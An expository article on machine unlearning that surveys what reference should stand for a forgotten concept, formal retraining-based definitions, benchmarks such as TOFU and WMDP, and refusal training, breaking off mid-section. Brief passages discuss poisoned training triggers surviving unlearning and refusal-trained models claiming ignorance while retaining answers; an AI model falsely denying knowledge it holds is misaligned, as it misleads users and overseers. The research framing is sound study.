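# What counts as the absence of a concept when a model is made to forget it

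## Why removing a concept needs a reference

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove something from a trained model, such as one person's data, a copyrighted book, an artist's style, or knowledge useful for building weapons. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, credit the term to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang. Most of the early work responded to European data protection law, which gives people a right to have a company erase their personal data. Researchers asked what that right could mean once the company has trained a model on the data. Erasing a row from a database is simple, but training a neural network spreads the effect of each example over millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can cleanly separate one example's effect from the rest.

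With generative models, the aim of unlearning widened to include suppressing unwanted outputs. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from removing the influence of training data, and argue that success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A company could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from its training data and train a new model on the rest, and the new model could still draw something very like Spiderman, because generative models generalise beyond their training data.

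With either aim, "stop producing X" is an incomplete instruction because it doesn't specify what the model should output instead. Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start from this gap in *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning*. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) asks who a language model should take Joe Biden to be if it has to forget that he is a politician. Similarly, an image classifier that has forgotten a class might guess at random on pictures of it, or be confidently wrong. Liu thinks any of these is possible and that the choice can be left to the practitioner.

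If a method doesn't specify what should replace a forgotten answer, the model may produce nonsense. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried a method that pushes a language model away from the correct answers about certain invented authors while keeping its other predictions steady. When they asked what was next in the career of one of these authors, Raven Marais, the model no longer gave the correct answer, but its reply was incoherent, beginning "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running". Gu and colleagues explain that a method that only pushes a model away from an answer has no endpoint to settle at, so its updates can wreck the model.

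A reference is an output, a value inside the network, or a whole model that stands for the concept's absence. Choosing one is a separate problem from deciding the scope of the request. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) observe in *Position* that "forget Stephen King" could cover King's biography, the novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. Even after settling the scope, someone would still have to decide what the model should answer when a user asks who wrote *The Shining*.

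### The vocabulary and the general objective

The training set, $D$, is all the data the model learned from. The forget set, $F$, is the part of $D$ that someone wants removed, and the retain set, $R$, is the rest. The original model is trained on all of $D$. The retrained model is trained from scratch on $R$ alone, using the same procedure. Under the formal definition of unlearning, the resulting model must be indistinguishable from the retrained model. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so unlearning methods adjust the original model instead.

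A forget set is a collection of examples, and a concept usually covers more than those examples. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore distinguish a model retrained without the forget set from one retrained without any example of the concept. If a developer removes three pictures of circles but leaves a thousand others in the training data, the retrained model still recognises circles.

Most methods that use a reference minimise some version of the following quantity:

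$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}\big[\mathrm{Dist}\big(r(\cdot\mid x),\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim R}\big[\mathrm{Dist}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x),\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights the method can change, and $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ for the probabilities the changed model gives to the possible outputs for a prompt $x$. The reference is $r(\cdot\mid x)$, and $p_0(\cdot\mid x)$ is the original model's output distribution. $\mathrm{Dist}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_y r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{p_\theta(y)}$, which is zero only when the two are identical. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the prompts in a set. The first term, called the forget term, moves outputs on the target concept towards the reference, and the second, the retain term, keeps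 other outputs close to the original model's. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much changes on retained material count relative to progress on forgetting.

The details vary between papers. Gu and colleagues weight the forget term, which only rescales the sum, and their retain term uses the correct answers instead of the original model's distribution. In a language model, both terms compare the probabilities of the next word (strictly, the next token) given the words so far, at every position in the answer.

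If the reference $r$ puts all its probability on a single answer $a$, the divergence reduces to $-\log p_\theta(a\mid x)$, the ordinary loss for training a model to say $a$. Training a model to reply "I do not know the answer" is therefore one case of the formula. *TOFU* includes such a method. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) builds on the same idea. It treats unlearning as matching one target distribution on forget data and another on retain data, and uses a refusal as the forget target. Plain gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the correct answer, has no reference.

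The retain term assumes that the original model is right about everything outside the forget set. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) objects that some of the original model's confidence on retained questions may have come from the forget set. A strong retain term preserves this extra confidence, which a model retrained without the forget set would lack.

Gu and colleagues found some direct evidence that the choice of $r$ affects the outcome. They took the targets that several methods construct for private facts, trained a fresh copy of the model on those targets alone, and tested how many of the facts the copy had learned. Targets made by toning down the original model's own predictions stayed close to its normal behaviour, but the copy still learned a good deal from them. It learned little from refusals, but these were far from anything the original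 model would have said. When the researchers varied the strength of the target within each of two methods, targets that revealed more of the facts went with worse forgetting, and targets further from the original model's behaviour went with more damage to its other abilities. The main analysis covers one small model and made-up private facts, so the general pattern is more useful than the exact numbers.

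### Where a reference enters

In the formula above, the reference is a training target, which the model learns to imitate. A reference can also be an evaluation standard, which a tester compares the finished model with, and the two may differ. Maini and colleagues train one model to say "I do not know" and then grade it against a model that never saw the forget set. That second model may well give a fluent guess instead, so the first could match its training target perfectly and still fail the evaluation.

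The reverse mistake, rewarding a model just for failing to give the old answer, is probably more common. Yoon and colleagues complain that many evaluations do this and have no retrained model to compare with. A model that refuses everything connected with the forget set then scores very well. But a retrained model often gives partly correct answers, so the lowest accuracy doesn't indicate that a model never learned the material.

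The remaining use is in ablation, where a researcher overwrites a value inside the network so that it no longer informs the output, and has to choose what to write there. Gu and colleagues pick out the largest activations (the numbers a layer passes on) at positions tied to a private person and set them to zero in a frozen copy of the model. They then build the training target mainly from this copy's output, so the method depends on zero being a reasonable stand-in for absence.

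An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used a more elaborate internal value. The researchers took the model's activations for the prompt "You are a novice at" some hazardous topic, subtracted those for "You are an expert at" the same topic, and trained the model to shift its activations on hazardous text in the resulting direction. They described this direction as representing the absence of knowledge, but it might equally represent how the model portrays a novice.

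The candidates that recur in the literature are these:

- The retrained model shows what the same training procedure produces when the forget set is missing.
- A refusal or a statement of ignorance gives away nothing about the concept and reads naturally to a user.
- Random labels, uniform probabilities or random activations aim to leave the model with no systematic preference for the old answer, and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) lists random labels among the standard methods for classifiers.
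- The unconditional output is what an image generator produces for an empty prompt, when nobody has asked for anything in particular.
- An anchor concept is a neighbour of the target concept, such as "a painting" for a particular painter's style, to which the method redirects prompts.
- A generic, plausible or next-best answer is the sort of thing a model might say about an unfamiliar person or book.
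- An internal state without information about the concept leaves later layers nothing to recover it from.

No fixed output on this list is safe to equate with ignorance. Cong and colleagues point out that a refusal matches the retrained model only where that model would also refuse, and a uniform target matches it only where the retrained model's probabilities are uniform.

### Two test beds

To check whether a reference matches real ignorance, a researcher needs a model that was never trained on the concept. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is attractive because it provides one. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto test bed for unlearning in language models. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. They train an existing language model further on all 4,000 pairs (fine-tuning), then apply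 an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For comparison, they fine-tune the same starting model on only the remaining authors. This "retain model" does not need to be retrained from scratch, because the earlier training data should contain nothing about people invented afterwards.

In a trial run with 50 invented authors, GPT-4 often produced birth years in the 1970s and book titles containing "echoes", "shadows" and "tides", patterns that another model might also produce. To make the authors in the final set really new, the researchers fixed birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' jobs and title words in advance.

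The central measurement is the truth ratio, which divides the average probability of several false answers to a question by the probability of a reworded true answer, with a correction for length. The ratio is low when a model has learned about the author. The benchmark computes these ratios over the forget set for the unlearned model and the retain model, then uses a statistical test to check whether the two sets of ratios could come from the same distribution. A high p-value counts as good forgetting. None of the four methods in the original paper reached 0.05 when forgetting two authors. The p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the discrepancy, so it can't be read as a distance between the models. The same discrepancy is easier to detect with twenty authors, who supply 400 questions, than with two, who supply 40.

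TOFU also shows that absolute scores can mislead. The language model Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 out of 1 on word overlap with the correct answers before fine-tuning, when it could not have known any of the authors, and 0.98 afterwards. It presumably scored above zero at first because the answers repeat much of the question and follow a predictable form. An unlearned model that scored zero would therefore be further from ignorance than one that scored 0.36.

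The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is closer to the problem that worries AI developers. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote them to test for precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. The unlearning method has no access to the questions and uses biology papers and computer security documents as the forget set, with general Wikipedia text as the retain set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this arrangement. The forget and retain labels are less exact than in TOFU. The Wikipedia text stands in for knowledge worth keeping and is not the rest of the training data. The forget texts may never have been in the training data either, as Triantafillou and colleagues note of work on large pretrained models in general.

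WMDP therefore comes without a retrained model, and Yoon and colleagues conclude that it measures the suppression of a capability. In practice, researchers use chance as the reference instead. Random guessing among four options gives 25 percent, and the early method of Li and colleagues brought the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr from 65.5 to 29.3 percent on the biology questions. A score this low suggests near-total ignorance, but a model that had read ordinary biology and no dangerous biology could perhaps rule out some options and do better than chance. Nobody has trained such a model to find out how much better. The same method also sharply reduced performance on introductory virology, which the researchers had hoped to preserve.

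*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) describes testing on invented data as a trade of realism for control. Benchmarks on real knowledge are closer to the actual task, but the experimenter does not know how often the material appeared in training. With invented data the experimenter does know, but the test covers only facts the model learned late in training and in a tidy format.

### An example in numbers

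A made-up example in the style of TOFU helps distinguish the candidates. Suppose the forget set describes a fictional author who writes in French, a user asks which language the author writes in, and the model can give only five answers. The probabilities below are also made up.

| Answer | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| French | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Spanish | 0.02 | 0.15 |
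| German | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| "I don't know" | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The original model has learned the fact and assigns it a probability close to 1. The retrained model's training data included nothing about this author but covered many others, most of whom write in English, so its prediction for this author favors English.

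## The model retrained without the data

The main attraction of retraining as a reference is that the developer chooses only which data to leave out, and training determines the model's probabilities. A developer who trains a model to refuse has to write the refusal, and one who redirects it to a neighbouring anchor concept has to pick that concept. In the example of the French author, nobody chose the retrained model's probabilities, and hardly anyone would have thought to specify 0.15 for Spanish.

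Retraining also suits people who object to the use of their data. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) begin *Making AI Forget You* with an email that one of them received from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records on half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted researchers to use their data, but researchers had already trained thousands of classifiers on the collection. These participants wanted their records to play no part in the classifiers, and a model trained without the records meets that request whatever it outputs.

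### From matching predictions to matching probabilities

Cao and Yang used retraining as the standard in their 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They were concerned with the "lineage" of a piece of data, meaning everything a system computes from it, directly or indirectly. For example, a member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search. Cao and Yang called unlearning complete if the system makes the same prediction as a system retrained without the data for every possible input. In practice, they measured the percentage of test inputs on which the two systems agreed, including those where both made the same mistake.

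For some simple algorithms, complete unlearning requires only basic arithmetic. A naive Bayes classifier estimates how common a feature is within a class by dividing one count by another. If 40 of the 100 malicious programs in the training data contain some feature, the estimate is 0.40. To forget one of those 40 programs, the system subtracts 1 from both counts and gets 39/99, or about 0.394, the same estimate retraining would give. On Zozzle, a malware detector that works this way, the update took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day.

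A neural network has no such counts to subtract from. Its training is also random, because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary between runs, so the same data can produce many different models. Cao and Yang dealt with this randomness by requiring the unlearned system to match only one of the possible retrained systems. This test is loose because an unlearning method could pass by always picking the possible retrained model that most resembled the original, even though that choice would depend on the deleted data.

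Ginart and colleagues closed this gap by defining deletion in terms of probability distributions. An operation deletes a data point if the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained from scratch without that point. Retraining always satisfies this definition, so they treat the remaining problem as one of reducing the computation needed. They also separate deletion from privacy, since an algorithm that published its entire dataset could still support deletion if it published the reduced dataset after each request.

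Exact equality is too much to expect from a quick adjustment to a trained model. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) relax it to approximate equality between probabilities. They explain why having weights close to those of a retrained model is not enough. In a linear model, for example, one weight may depend on a single training example and be exactly zero without it. Shrinking this weight to 0.001 brings the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees that the weight isn't zero knows the example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues therefore add random noise during training to hide any trace the removal step leaves.

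Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, extended the guarantee to long sequences of additions and deletions. They also asked whether the guarantee has to cover everything a company stores or only the model it publishes. A company could publish a model with noise added and keep the version without noise for its next update. An outsider who sees only the published model learns nothing improper about the deleted data, but the stored version may still contain traces of it. Letting the company keep that version reduces the computation needed for unlearning, but requires trust in the company's security.

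### The formal definition

Write $A$ for the training algorithm, so that $A(D)$ is the original model and $A(R)$ the retrained model, with $R = D\setminus F$. The unlearning algorithm $U$ takes the original model, the forget set and the training data, and produces a new model. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues adapt from Neel and colleagues, $U$ achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if both of these inequalities hold for every dataset $D$, every forget set $F$ and every collection $B$ of possible models:

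$$\Pr[U(A(D),F,D)\in B]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(R)\in B]+\delta$$

$$\Pr[A(R)\in B]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),F,D)\in B]+\delta$$

The collection $B$ can stand for any property of a model, such as naming French as its top answer about the invented author. The probabilities are over the random choices in training and unlearning. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the ratio exceeds that limit. Suppose 20 percent of retrained models name French as their top answer. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, and roughly 17 to 23 percent of unlearned models must do the same.

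Because there are two inequalities, an unlearned model can fail by giving the old answer too rarely as well as too often. If an unlearning method produced models that always refused to answer the question, none would name French, and the second inequality would fail because it would require 0.20 to be at most 0.01.

Setting both numbers to zero gives the exact equality of Ginart and colleagues. If only $\varepsilon$ is zero, $\delta$ limits the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. The distance is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. Yoon and colleagues allow models to be compared by their behaviour instead of their weights, so the distance also applies to the five possible answers about the invented author. The original model's answers are 0.74 away from the retrained model's. If $\delta$ is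 zero instead, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least 3.2 for the original model to pass, because the probability of English rises from 0.02 to 0.50. This is the largest relative change among the five answers, although nobody asked the model to forget English.

Proofs that a method meets the definition exist mainly for simple models. Guo and colleagues prove their guarantee for linear classifiers, and Neel and colleagues work with convex models, where every local minimum of the training error is a global minimum. For the approximate methods used on neural networks, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are generally unknown. The definition then serves as a standard for testing, and a test can check only a few of the properties that $B$ ranges over.

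Even a proof leaves some privacy risks open. Neel and colleagues point out that the usual guarantee covers the model after deletion and doesn't limit what someone could learn by comparing that model with a saved copy of the original. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) criticises existing definitions for a related reason, that people may decide what to delete after seeing earlier models. If several users see a model trained partly on one person's record and delete their own data because of what it shows, their choices carry information about that person, and a model retrained on the data they left might too.

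### When correct unlearning changes nothing

Retraining without an example may make no visible difference. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, supplies a way to measure this. For the $i$-th training example, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the memorization score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,D,i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

The first term is the probability that a model $f$ trained on all the data gives the example's label. The second is the same probability when the example is left out of training. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate a high score with a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model can learn this label, but it would almost never predict it without training on the photograph, so the score might be 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94. For an ordinary photograph of a cat with the right label, it might be 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02. Feldman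 suggests treating a label as memorized when the score exceeds some fixed value such as 0.5.

Memorization in this sense can make a model more accurate. Feldman argues that most datasets contain many rare kinds of example, some of which appear only once. From a single appearance, a learning algorithm can't distinguish a rare but real kind of bird from a meaningless oddity, so it is most accurate if it memorizes both. In a numerical example with 50,000 kinds of item and 50,000 samples, about 17 percent of the samples are the only one of their kind. An algorithm that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

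If an example's memorization score is near zero, the original model already behaves like the retrained one on that example, and no unlearning is needed. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues tested this in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled photographs. They ranked the training images by memorization score and built forget sets from the 3,000 lowest, the 3,000 highest and the 3,000 nearest to 0.5. They checked how closely each model matched a retrained model's accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and new images. With no unlearning at all, the original model matched the retrained model well when the forget set held the least memorized images, but very badly when it held the most memorized. Several unlearning methods also left accuracy on the least memorized images very high, as the definition predicts.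 A tester who expected accuracy on the forget set to collapse would have wrongly marked these results as failures.

A low score doesn't prove that the model kept nothing, though. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes two very similar images of the same class that look unlike everything else in the dataset. Each gets a low score even if the model has memorized both, because removing one leaves the other to learn from. Removing both could change the model a great deal. The score depends on what else is in the training data, so adding the scores of single examples won't reliably predict the effect of removing a group.

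The same limit applies to differential privacy, which covers training methods that add enough noise that no single example changes the probabilities of the resulting models by much. Guo and colleagues note that a model trained this way already satisfies their definition for any one example, so the removal method can return it unchanged. Triantafillou and colleagues add that the guarantee weakens as the forget set grows, with a bound of $\varepsilon$ for one record becoming $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ records. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, deleting one record can change a probability by a factor of at most 1.105. For fifty records the limit is $e^5$, or about 148, which is too loose to guarantee much about a book or a subject.

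### Untraining and unlearning

A person who asks a company to delete one ordinary photograph may be satisfied with a model that doesn't change, but a developer who wants a model to lose a dangerous skill would not be. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have been using one word for both goals, and they propose separate terms. *Untraining* removes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set, while *unlearning* removes the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent.

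Untraining and unlearning each have a different retrained model as a reference. Untraining, which the classic definition above describes, should match $A(D\setminus F)$, the model retrained without the forget set $F$. Unlearning should match $A(D\setminus F^{*})$, where $F^{*}$ is the set of all training examples that show the behaviour. $F$ may contain only a few of these examples, but if it contains all of them, the two jobs are the same.

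One illustration of the difference between untraining and unlearning uses a dataset of simple shapes, all of which the original model classifies correctly. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the circles right because other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because fewer stars remain. Perfect unlearning removes the behaviour "being a circle or a star", so the model gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set, but still classifies the other shapes correctly. The illustration assumes that a model trained without circles or stars would fail on all of them, though a real model might sometimes guess right.

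The effect of untraining depends on how much the removed examples influenced the model's predictions about those examples and about others. If both influences were small, untraining changes nothing. If the examples influenced only predictions about themselves, like the mislabelled cat, the model forgets only those examples. If they also supported other predictions, those get worse too. The difference between untraining and unlearning is clearest in a model trained with differential privacy. Untraining one example requires no change, but unlearning the concept behind it could require a large one, since the model may have learned the concept very well without memorizing any single instance.

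This distinction affects which tests make sense. In a membership inference attack, a tester tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. A failed attack on the forget set is good evidence of untraining but poor evidence of unlearning, because the model may retain what it learned about the subject from examples that nobody listed. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed for untraining worked when researchers had found all the bad examples but failed catastrophically when they had found only some.

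Retraining loses part of its appeal for this kind of unlearning because someone has to decide which examples belong to a concept, whereas a company can simply list one customer's records. Bogen and colleagues ask whether removing Spiderman means removing photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes. A cautious developer could also remove everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, but would lose a great deal unrelated to the request. Each choice of examples leads to a different retrained model. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a small forget set doesn't determine which behaviour it represents, and that in practice nobody may be able to list all of $F^{*}$.

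For some abilities, there may be no natural set of training examples to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, a vision model's ability to find the boundaries of objects, which almost any photograph could contribute to. They restrict their definition to concepts for which removing a well-defined part of the data gives a meaningful reference, and suggest that more general capabilities may need a different definition. It isn't obvious whether their definition covers skills such as persuasion or planning, which a model could also pick up from nearly any kind of text.

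### Deletion defined by data or by policy

Yoon and colleagues, writing in the same year, would reserve "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, where the forget set is precise and the goal is to match a model retrained without it. They would give other goals names such as suppression, editing or alignment. Because the term is used in different ways, readers of recent papers have to check which retrained model, if any, a method is supposed to match.

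Their reason is that many requests to forget depend on a policy, not a dataset. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France. Should it also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? If the goal is to forget how to make bombs, should the model lose only step-by-step instructions, or the chemistry behind them as well? Facts about the training data don't determine the answers, so the developer has to choose what the model should and shouldn't do. Forgetting then succeeds if the model complies with that choice.

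Their definition is narrower than the everyday sense of forgetting, but it can require more. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model, without authorization, on mathematical reasoning traces, which are worked solutions written by another developer's model. The company's model gets better at mathematics in general. This improvement is a derived capability, a general skill that a model gained at least partly from the forget set and can use far beyond those examples. If the company later has to remove the traces, it could train the model to refuse the questions in that dataset. The model could then pass a simple test while keeping all of the improvement.

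Under the formal definition, the model must also lose whatever improvement came from the traces. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the original model solves 70 percent of new mathematics problems and a model retrained without the traces solves 50 percent. After unlearning, the original model should solve 50 percent, and solving none would be as wrong as still solving 70 percent. To check this, a tester needs problems from outside the forget set and a retrained model for comparison. Yoon and colleagues accept that losing a useful skill is uncomfortable. The loss seems fair here, since the skill is most of what the company gained by using the data.

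Poisoned data raise the same issue. An attacker can add training examples that make a model misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears. This harmful behaviour can persist even if the model doesn't remember the examples. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned examples and existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the effect.

### Objections to the retrained model

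Yoon and colleagues also list objections to their own position. One is that many researchers already use "unlearning" for any method that makes a model forget something, and could add qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues would accept this if each qualifier came with its own standard of evidence. Another objection is that users only care whether the model reveals the information. Yoon and colleagues agree that non-disclosure is often enough, but reply that hidden influence can survive in derived capabilities, or come back when someone rewords the question or trains the model a little further.

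One objection to using the retrained model as the reference is that a model without the relevant data may hallucinate. In the example of the French author, the retrained model's most likely answer is English, which is false, and "I don't know" would probably serve a user better. Yoon and colleagues reply that unlearning concerns the influence of data, not accuracy, so if the retrained model makes things up, a correctly unlearned model should too. This is consistent, but it implies that the retrained model can be a bad guide to how a deployed assistant should behave. A developer who wants the assistant to admit uncertainty needs a further policy that deliberately departs from the retrained model.

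Duplicated information causes the opposite problem. If the retain set contains a paraphrase of a deleted document, or an independent source for the same fact, the retrained model may still answer correctly, which looks like failure to someone who wanted the answer gone. Yoon and colleagues argue that the model may use data it has permission to use, and that only a policy could require it to withhold the answer. This reasoning works well when a person withdraws consent to one record, but badly for dangerous knowledge, where it doesn't matter which document the model learned it from.

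Retraining is also expensive, and researchers outside the company usually lack the data to try. Yoon and colleagues answer that a goal can be clear even when it is hard to reach, and that researchers who can't retrain should name the best available substitute. They suggest repeating only the stage of training that included the forget set, running the comparison on a smaller model, or using a copy saved before the forget set entered training. Each substitute introduces its own error. The saved copy, for instance, also lacks everything else the model learned afterwards, so a difference between the two doesn't show that the forget set still has an influence. Yoon and colleagues successfully defend the definition, but testers of the largest models still have to rely on approximations whose accuracy they can't easily check.

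### How far the definition matches the law

The legal motive for retraining a model without someone's data is the European right to erasure, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has some exceptions. Researchers often assume that this right extends to models trained on the data, but Bogen and colleagues say this is still debated. They consider it extreme to read the right as requiring a company to destroy a whole model at one person's request, so retraining without that person's data looks like a sensible middle course.

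Retraining without the data fits best when the complaint is about consent. If a company used someone's records without permission, retraining without them may be enough, even if the new model can still make inferences about that person from other people's data. But the company first has to find the records. Bogen and colleagues consider a person who wants their pictures removed from an image generator, and ask whether the forget set should include family photographs or photographs with the person in the background. The data may also be held outside the model. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) applies the deletion requirement to the whole organisation that collects the data, and uses the definition of Ginart and colleagues for the part that trains models.

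Retraining without the data fits worse when the complaint is about what the model produces. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who prompts a model with the address and demographic details of a person whose records were not in the training data. A model that has learned from similar people may correctly infer the person's health status. The retraining meets the definition, but the person's privacy still suffers. Regulators in California count such inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone.

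CommonCanvas, an image generator, is a real case involving copyright. Its developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse them. The training data contain no unlicensed copies of Disney's images of Mickey Mouse, but they include people's own photographs, some apparently from Disney World. When a user asks for Mickey Mouse, the model can draw something that a court might find substantially similar to the character. Bogen and colleagues treat CommonCanvas as roughly what retraining without the protected images would produce, and such a model doesn't solve the copyright owner's problem.

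They also warn against using a retrained model as evidence in court. A company might train a model without an artist's work, show that it produces similar pictures, and argue that the work wasn't the cause. But copies or imitations of the work may remain in the training data. An artist who showed that the retrained model's pictures were different would have a better argument, but still a flawed one, because two models trained on identical data can also produce different pictures.

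Harmless material can add up to dangerous knowledge. Bogen and colleagues note that a student could work out formulas for toxic molecules from a high school chemistry course. A model retrained without the explicitly dangerous documents might still be able to do the same, and removing all of high school chemistry would be far too much. A user can also paste the missing information into a prompt and ask the model to reason about it.

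The law has sometimes required suppression. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on requests to remove personal information from Google's search results. According to Bogen and colleagues, Google had to stop showing the information in the relevant countries but did not necessarily have to delete it from storage. A company under a similar order for a language model would have to make the model withhold the information, even if a model retrained without the data would still give it.

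## Refusal and stated ignorance

When the harm is disclosure, as when a chatbot repeats someone's home address, a refusal withholds the information and shows the user that no answer is coming. A model that has lost a fact without learning what to say instead may make something up. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, give the example of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from sale because of severe cardiovascular risks. After one unlearning method, the model invented a description of the drug, and after another it repeated meaningless tokens. For a patient, "I don't know" would have been safer than either response.

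Retraining doesn't solve this problem. In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used invented contracts between invented companies, one of which took effect on 06-02-1998. A model retrained without that contract gave the date as 05-09-2002, while a model that had unlearned it by their method replied that it could not determine the date. They define controllability as a model's ability to say that it cannot answer, in coherent text that fits the question, and they want researchers to judge all unlearning methods by it.

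### "I won't say" and "I don't know"

A model that says "I can't discuss that" is stating a policy, which it can follow whether or not it has the information. If it says "I don't know" while it still has the answer, it is making a false claim about its knowledge. The refusals that Maini and colleagues wrote for TOFU include both kinds, such as "I'm afraid I can't provide an answer to that" and "I don't have that information". Another, "That hasn't been included in my training data", would be false even after perfect erasure, because the forget set was part of the training data.

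In the example of the French author, a model can output "I don't know" and still retain the answer. Suppose refusal training raises the probability of "I don't know" from 0.01 to 0.95 and shrinks the other four answers in proportion. The probability of French drops from 0.94 to about 0.05, so the model rarely outputs it. But French still makes up 95 percent (0.94/0.99) of the replies that aren't refusals, the same as before the training, compared with 21 percent (0.20/0.95) in the retrained model.

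Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, use a similar idea as a test. They give the model four possible answers, don't allow it to refuse, and record where it ranks the correct one. For a true "I don't know", the correct answer should have no advantage over the others. It also shouldn't always come last, because anyone could then recover it by picking the lowest-ranked option. They also require the model to state that the information is unavailable and to keep answering everything else. They call the combination "honest ignorance".

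A model that has only learned to refuse fails this test. One method that steered the model towards refusing did well in ordinary conversation, but when the model couldn't refuse, it picked the correct answer 45.83 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Chen and colleagues' own method trains the model to refuse and separately lowers the probability of the words that carry the answer. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it moved the average rank of the correct answer from 1.47 to 2.63, close to the 2.5 expected from random ranking. When they left out the second part of the method, the model refused almost as well but picked the correct answer half the time.

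The forgetting carried over only partly to new questions. On the benchmark's separate test set for this, the full method left the same model with 40 percent accuracy, down from about 61. The model's "I don't know" was therefore closer to the truth for the questions used in training than for the people those questions were about.

### How models learn to refuse

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on refusals with the ordinary training loss, $-\log p_\theta(a\mid x)$. The refusal $a$ comes from a list of templates, so the reference is a probability distribution over many ways of saying "I don't know". *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) includes a version called IDK+RT, which also trains on retained questions. The exact wording of the refusal seems to matter little. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports complete forgetting, by its own measure, whether the target was "No idea"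 or "Don't know that".

The true answer doesn't appear in this formula. Its probability falls only because all the probabilities have to add up to 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) brings it in by pairing a preferred answer $a^+$, the refusal, with a rejected answer $a^-$, the truth:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(a^+\mid x)}{p_0(a^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(a^-\mid x)}{p_0(a^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

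Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable and the true answer less probable than under the original model. Because the loss depends only on the difference between these two changes, it can be low when the refusal becomes much more probable, even if the true answer becomes only slightly less so.

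Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found signs that refusal training leaves much of the knowledge in place. They translated TOFU into four more languages and used DPO to train models to prefer refusals. A model that had learned the facts in English scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about the authors to be forgotten. Refusal training in English cut the score by 90 points, but the same training in Chinese cut it by only about 7, with a margin of error of 9. They recovered about 50 percent of the unlearned knowledge in one model and 90 percent in another by intervening on activations, without further training.

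LUNAR, the method of Shen and colleagues, changes activations inside the network. It needs a set $Q$ of prompts that the model already declines to answer. At one layer, it takes the average activation for these prompts and subtracts the average for the forget set:

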